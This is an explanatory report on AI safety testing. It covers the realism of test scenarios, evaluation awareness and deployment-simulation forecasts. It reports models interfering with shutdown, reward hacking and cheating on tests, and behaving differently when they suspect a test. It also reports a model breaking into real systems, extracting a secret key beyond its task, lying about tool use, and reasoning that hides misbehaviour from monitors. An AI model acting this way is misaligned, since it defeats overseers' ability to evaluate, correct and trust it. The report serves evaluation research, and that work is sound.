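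A test transcript that fools the judge in 5 of 25 pairs has a win rate of 20%. If the judge could not tell tests from real sessions at all, the average win rate would be about 50%.

The team wrote five reward-hacking briefs of the kind described above and ran ten audits per brief. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. The judge compared the last branch of each audit with 25 real sessions in which the study's first author had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

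The average win rate was 4.6% with the standard version of Petri. It rose to 32.8% when the team gave the auditor a folder of real system prompts (standing instructions), tool definitions and software projects that it could copy or adapt. Providing only the prompts and tool definitions also helped substantially. Both versions did better than an existing filter, in which another model blocks the auditor's unrealistic actions and asks for a rewrite.

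The folder contained projects that closely matched the briefs, such as a real bug in plotting software for a scenario about plotting. When the projects were less relevant, realism was only slightly lower, although the auditor more often made up its own projects instead. In one scenario, the team also examined the reasons the judge gave for identifying the test. With real materials, the judge cited an overly clean transcript much less often, but cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because real projects are more complicated and so harder for the auditor to simulate consistently.

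At 32.8%, the judge still identified the test in about two-thirds of pairs. The greater realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Recognising a test may have little effect on cheating, or the improved audits may still have been too easy to recognise. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

### When the task gives the test away

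The same materials helped little in a scenario with higher stakes, where the target receives information that a new model is about to replace it and has the opportunity to interfere with the shutdown. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4 as the target because it had often prevented shutdowns in earlier tests. They compared the audits with 30 real transcripts: ten coding sessions, ten chatbot conversations containing harmful requests, and ten chatbot conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

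| Shutdown scenario | Realism win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original brief, with real materials | Near 0 |
| More detailed and realistic brief | 15.0 |
| More detailed brief, with real materials | 19.3 |

Rewriting the brief helped more than using real materials, which suggests that the situation itself looked like a test. Souly and colleagues call awareness that comes from the situation task-driven, to distinguish it from environment-driven awareness, which comes from unconvincing files, tools or users.

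Researchers took ordinary tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code and had an auditor recreate them with realistic instructions and tools. The best model tested could tell the recreations from the real sessions only 62% of the time, and most models did worse than guessing. The same models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as artificial, often because the situations were so sensitive.

The win rate partly measures how unusual a situation is, so even a well-made scenario can have a low one. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. A fairer comparison for the shutdown scenario would use real transcripts with equally high stakes, but scenarios are invented because such transcripts are scarce.

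The study also used few real transcripts, and they came from narrow sources. Its method did not carry over to ordinary chat, where showing the auditor real users' messages hardly made its own messages more realistic.

### Newer models and more realistic audits

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to improve the auditor's actions one at a time. The auditor wrote four drafts of each action and revised each draft twice, using criticism from a copy of the target. The copy then chose the draft that looked most like real use. The table shows realism win rates, where each model judged audits of itself.

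| Target and judge | Standard audit (%) | Revised actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 |

Differences between the rows partly reflect how well each model spots tests. In a related experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the audit more realistic than real use 66% of the time, even without revisions. An audit can't be more real than real use, so a figure above 50% means the model was relying on misleading clues.

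The gains are partly expected, because the model that scored the audits also helped revise them. Zhou's X-ray editor had the same weakness, since one classifier both guided and scored it. However, two other models that read the transcripts also found that the targets voiced suspicion less often in the revised audits. This suggests the improvement is real, though the effect was less clear for GPT-5.5, which seldom voiced suspicion anyway.

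The team also ran targets inside a coding agent's real software, instead of having the auditor imitate it. On a set of coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the other four models stayed at 3% or below.

When the audits were made more realistic, scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the four target models and fell for GPT-5.5. The revisions also changed the scenarios, so the models' recognition of the test may not be the cause. Harmful requests became less blunt and came more gradually, often as part of routine work. In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The revised audits no longer created the circumstances that prompted those steps. Some audits also followed their briefs less closely, with the score for GPT-5.5's audits falling from 0.88 to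 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers would have to make the environment more convincing without changing the request or the pressure on the target.

Another approach is to start with a real session and invent only the end. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut public coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. The continued sessions had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that an auditor built from scratch. In 900 such audits, no target's output stated outright that it was being tested, and five expressed uncertainty.

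The judge saw both the real opening and the invented ending, so a convincing opening may have made up for a weak ending. The temptations were also modest, such as using a colleague's login to submit code. It would be much harder to continue an ordinary coding session into a decision about a model's own shutdown without an abrupt change of subject.

### Suspicion in 96% of cases

In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report on how easily people and programs can oversee AI agents. In one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as intended. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the same figure.

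A model can mention that a scenario might be a test without believing that it is one. Souly and colleagues found that models often mention the possibility, then carry out the task and later reason as if the situation were real. The rate at which a model mentions a possible test also needs to be compared with the rate in real use, which OpenAI has measured for its own models by replaying real conversations. Above all, the rate does not show whether the model would have acted differently without the suspicion.

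That difference determines how far the test result can be trusted. Suppose a model takes a share a of test scenarios to be tests. If it acts harmfully at rate r₁ in those and at rate r₂ in the rest, then

observed rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose r₂ is 1%. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test, 500 runs should contain about five harmful actions, and the chance of seeing none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Now suppose it believes it is in a test in 96% of runs and never acts harmfully in those. The observed rate is then 0.04 × 1% = 0.04%, and the chance of seeing no harmful action in 500 runs is 82%. Under this second assumption, 500 runs without a harmful action are almost no evidence against an r₂ of 1%, though they would be strong evidence if the model's belief made no difference to its behavior.

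A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse in it than in real use. If the model treated the tests it recognized as games and acted harmfully in 3% of them, the observed rate of harmful behavior would be 2.92%, nearly three times its rate elsewhere.

Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested influences what it does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts met that standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so the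 difference between them is not the share of suspicions that had no effect on a substantive choice.

A more direct way to measure the effect is to edit the scenario. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one scenario, and being told about a test may affect a model differently from working it out. It still shows that an awareness rate is not enough to correct a test score, because models can respond very differently to the same information.

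### Can a safe test represent a dangerous deployment?

Better files and more natural users may make a scenario more convincing, but some AI safety researchers argue that tests will always give a model less power over the world than useful deployments do. This is because a test must limit the harm that a model nobody yet trusts can do. For example, an agent that handles a company's payments moves real money when deployed, but only changes entries in a dummy database when tested. Real payments have consequences beyond the database, and a sufficiently capable model might find evidence of them.

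The argument requires only that the model recognise some of the real situations in which it could do great harm, because its behaviour there could then differ from anything seen in tests. Measuring evaluation awareness does not solve this problem, because checking the measure would require data from dangerous deployments. An imitation deployment cannot supply this data, because it has to be safe too. Even the real transcripts used to calculate realism win rates come mostly from ordinary coding and chat, in which a model can do little damage. Importance weighting cannot help either, because the tests never include situations in which the model has dangerous power.

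This seems right about what tests can guarantee, but a difference between test and deployment distorts the results only if the model notices and acts on it. Current models can be badly wrong about which situation they are in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the test instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in the AISI incident, too, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were simulated.

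These mistakes show that models do not reliably distinguish tests from reality, at least when their instructions are misleading. This is limited reassurance, because the models mistook reality for a test, and the argument concerns models that correctly recognise reality. The low win rates for newer models also suggest that they find the difference easier to recognise, at least when they can compare two transcripts.

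The argument also would not apply to a model that noticed the difference but behaved the same way. Experiments such as the added line about a benchmark can show that a model lacks this consistency but cannot prove that a model has it, since every version of the scenario is still a test.

The other reply is that tests can find failures even if they cannot rule them out. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In their replications of the incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that the targets were simulated therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. Tests can also reveal differences between models. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about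 twice as often as Opus 4.6, though it warned that evaluation awareness complicated the results.

Clean results are weaker evidence. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. How much this matters depends on how much power the model would have in deployment. A clean result is a reasonable guide to the payments agent's behavior if a person must approve every payment, since the agent can then do little more damage than it could in the test, but it is a much weaker guide if the agent can transfer any sum on its own.

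## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

To make its pre-release tests resemble real use, OpenAI now takes conversations that people had with an earlier language model and has the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. The method estimates how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, unlike invented scenarios, which show what a model might do in a dangerous situation.

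### From old conversations to a forecast

A simulation has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Run an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
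4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions that a grading model will use to detect each kind. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The same grader checks conversations before and after release, so the comparison tests forecasts of what the grader will flag. If the grader misses half of all lies in both sets of conversations, a forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release and still be half the true rate.

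### What the replay holds fixed

Each replay shows how the new model would have replied at one point in a conversation it never had. A developer can obtain this counterfactual by running the model, whereas a bank cannot find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. However, the replay supplies only one reply. It does not show what the user would have written next, just as a recorded drive does not show how other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre.

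The earlier turns are also a problem because they contain the old model's replies. Suppose a user asked for a spreadsheet formula, got a wrong one and complained. If the new model would have given the right formula, the user would have had no reason to complain. The prefixes therefore include complaints about the old model's mistakes but not the new model's. The replay may also miss faults that build up over several replies, such as encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally.

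Stopping after one reply also means that no user responds to it, and that response can show whether the reply was bad. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using such responses to find unknown faults. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

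The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. The team also left out business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results concern ordinary chat.

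The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concerned misleading the user, for instance by inventing a search result. The team compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One assumed that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. The other used "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. To turn failure rates on these prompts into forecasts of real rates, the team fitted a line for each category to the results of only three earlier models, so one unusual result could easily skew the line.

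Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if neither method were better.

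| Version of the forecasts | Against "same rate as last time" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, with a more realistic replay | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April 20, with errors in the alternatives corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The last row uses the best data, but the team found the errors only after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the 0.047 as confirmation. In one error, GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been mistyped as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting it removed the simulation's apparent advantage and left the old rates slightly ahead.

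### Will a fault become more common?

The team compared replays by the old and new models to predict whether a rate would rise or fall. For hate, the replayed rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both replayed rates were too low, but the comparison correctly predicted an increase.

Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0% on the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging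 prompts in 7.

These cases were chosen with hindsight. Before release, nobody knows which rates will change a lot, so a developer needs to know how often a predicted change comes true. In the published figures for harmful content, the replays predicted 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, and 10 of them went in the predicted direction. That is still a good record, although some of the predictions are based on very few replies. For example, the predicted rise in extremism with GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, is a difference of one reply in 200,000.

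### Forecasting the rate itself

A model's developers also want to know how common each fault will be. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Fault (per 100,000 replies) | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
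| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

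That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

The overall test used a score that measures how surprising the real count is under each forecast. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

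loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N

The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate, K/N. Common faults affect the total loss most, so three categories largely decided the result. The simulation did much better than the old rates on lying about tools and worse by nearly the same amount on fabricated facts. The old rates also did better on calculator hacking, which gave them the lower total loss. Without that category, the two methods' totals would have been almost equal.

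Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer with GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The first comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those categories. The simulation is useful mainly as a warning of large changes, and the calculator error shows that it can miss one.

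### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. For each fault,

forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ own replay) × (own replay ÷ real rate)

where "own replay" is the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.4's conversations. In the first bracket, the model and the replay software are the same, so any difference comes from the conversations. In the second, the conversations come from the same deployment, so any difference comes from the replay environment, apart from chance.

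Changes in the conversations never caused an error of more than a factor of about 2.5. The replay environment must therefore have made the calculator forecast wrong by a factor of at least eight (21/2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because their software differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since corrected.

The same comparison shows how much it mattered that the old model had written the earlier turns, since GPT-5.4 wrote them in its own replay. The forecast for encouraging emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three. The old model's earlier replies may have contributed to this error, but they probably do not explain all of it. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar. The effect of old conversations could be much larger with a much more capable model, because people may use it for different things.

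A developer can estimate the environment error before release by having the old model replay its own conversations. For harassment, GPT-5.2's replay gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the same method lowers the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the real rate of 11.4. The environment error evidently varies between models or is partly chance, so a simple correction is unreliable.

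In a typical category, real rates also varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations. When OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5, it warned that the forecasts reflected one point in time and that users' conversations change over time.

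### Finding faults nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the method's third step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of that model's replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is encouraging because the fault can be absent from the old conversations, as long as it appears when the new model continues them. But this is a single success, found in retrospect, with a fairly common fault.

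The search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues calculate what this rules out. A fault that occurred in 0.00286% of conversations would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times would be 0.5%. If there were ten such faults, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the search always notices a fault that appears ten times, and the rediscovery of one fault is not enough evidence to establish that.

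### Do replays look like tests?

Evaluation awareness is less of a problem when the user's messages are real. The team asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or a test. The team also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how people would oversee or grade it.

| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test (%) | Mentioned an alignment test (%) | Reasoned about oversight (%) |
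|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

The model recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each ordinary evaluation as tests, including those from two private OpenAI evaluations. Many were easy to recognise because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

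The comparison shows that replays are far less recognisable than invented tests, but not that they are better than every alternative. OpenAI notes that many of its older evaluations also use real conversations and are not easily recognised either. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the change of style.

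Replayed conversations made the model slightly less suspicious that it was being tested than real ones did. In a discussion of the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what triggers this suspicion and whether the same situations matter for safety. A reply named tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, and suggested that they explain the difference. If so, the replay looked less like a test partly because it was less realistic. Average suspicion is also weak evidence about dangerous situations, which are rare in ordinary chat.

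### Inventing the results of tools

A chat reply may need no tools, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other systems. Rebuilding all those systems as they were at the time is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tool results, as the auditor does in Petri's invented scenarios, but gave it much more to work from:

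- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result, including any temporary failure.
- **A copy of the code from that time.** The simulator can run commands on the copy and return the real output.
- **Past tool calls from other sessions.** These show what the results of each tool usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up information without changing anything.

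The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.5 continued sessions that GPT-5.4 had begun, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 tried to tell the real ending from the simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the extra material and in 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result applies to one judge, the same model that simulated the tools. It may overlook its own mistakes, and the team had tuned the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. Comparing the simulated rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). Williams and colleagues also forecast rates for GPT-5.5 but do not compare the forecasts with its later behaviour.

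OpenAI has since used the method on a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages. Both models had the same tasks, so differences in users' requests cannot explain the gap, which is also too large to be plausibly due to chance.

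Astra may also have had fewer serious flags because it suspected a test. Its written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so part of the difference between them and Astra may reflect Astra's habits and not the simulation. Serious flags were still about 57% less common for Astra than for Sol when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, but this check would miss any suspicion that a model did not write down.

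The other explanation is that the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's tests found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the main contributors to the deployment simulation study, as being "deeply worried" by this trend. If the grader needs the reasoning to detect a fault, the replay cannot show whether a drop in flags comes from better behaviour or less legible reasoning.

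### Public conversations for outside auditors

No outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts, and doing so would require OpenAI's private conversations. As a substitute for those conversations, the team tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

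GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting fault rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, and without it the average error for faults such as misleading the user rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that increase could be due to chance.

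Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat conversations revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though they were more than a year older than the model. But errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks as in the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

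Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri's invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of these models were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.973). The agreement may mean that WildChat prompts reveal a general tendency to behave well that extends to high stakes. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a more cautious explanation, that ordinary faults such as poor instruction-following drive much of Petri's overall score. Both measures showed a similar trend over time, so general progress could account for much of the agreement too.

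An OpenAI model judged all the replies and may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. WildChat is public, so companies can train on it. If they do, it may stop being a fair sample of unfamiliar conversations, as happened with older image tests.

### Faults too rare to appear

Like fatal crashes, the worst faults may be too rare to show up in a sample of affordable size. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a million replays is

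1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, it would take about 30 million replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handles a billion conversations a day would produce that fault about 100 times a day. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

Targeted tests can find misbehaviour that random replays miss. In one test from the Astra system card, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises with an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in only 0.135% of the model's continuations. The two figures measure different things, so both tests are needed.

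Williams and colleagues propose combining the approaches through stratified sampling. This means replaying more of the conversations in which a fault is likely, then giving each of those less weight in the estimate. Suppose the fault occurs only when a user has given the model a password. If 1% of conversations are of this kind and one in 100,000 of them produces the fault, the overall rate is one in 10 million. A random million contains only 10,000 of these conversations. If the developer instead replays 500,000 with passwords and 500,000 without, the sample should contain about five faults, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. With five faults, the estimate is

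0.01 × 5/500,000 + 0.99 × 0/500,000 = 1/10,000,000

The developer needs about 50 million stored conversations to find 500,000 with passwords, and a classifier to pick them out. It also has to know that passwords matter. A single fault among the other conversations would add 0.99/500,000, or about two in a million, to the estimate. That is 20 times the rate from the risky group, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on one reply. OpenAI has since announced LASER, which combines classifiers with reasoning models to select conversations for safety evaluation.

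A model's replies also vary by chance, so a conversation that can trigger a fault may not do so in a single replay. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes importance sampling to estimate how often rare harmful replies occur. The evaluator draws replies from a source that produces harmful ones more often and weights each by how much less likely the tested model is to write it. If a reply has a probability of one in a million under the tested model and one in 100 under the other source, it counts as 1/10,000 of a reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a smaller test to the risk at deployment scale, but its forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test questions.

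None of these methods can test a model on kinds of conversations that nobody has had yet. Old conversations revealed calculator hacking because people were already asking questions that could trigger it. If a new model is the first that can make payments, no stored conversation contains a request to send money through it, and reweighting the stored conversations cannot produce an estimate for such requests. Developers would have to write the requests themselves, guess how often people will make them, and simulate the payments. They could check the guess only after people started using the feature.
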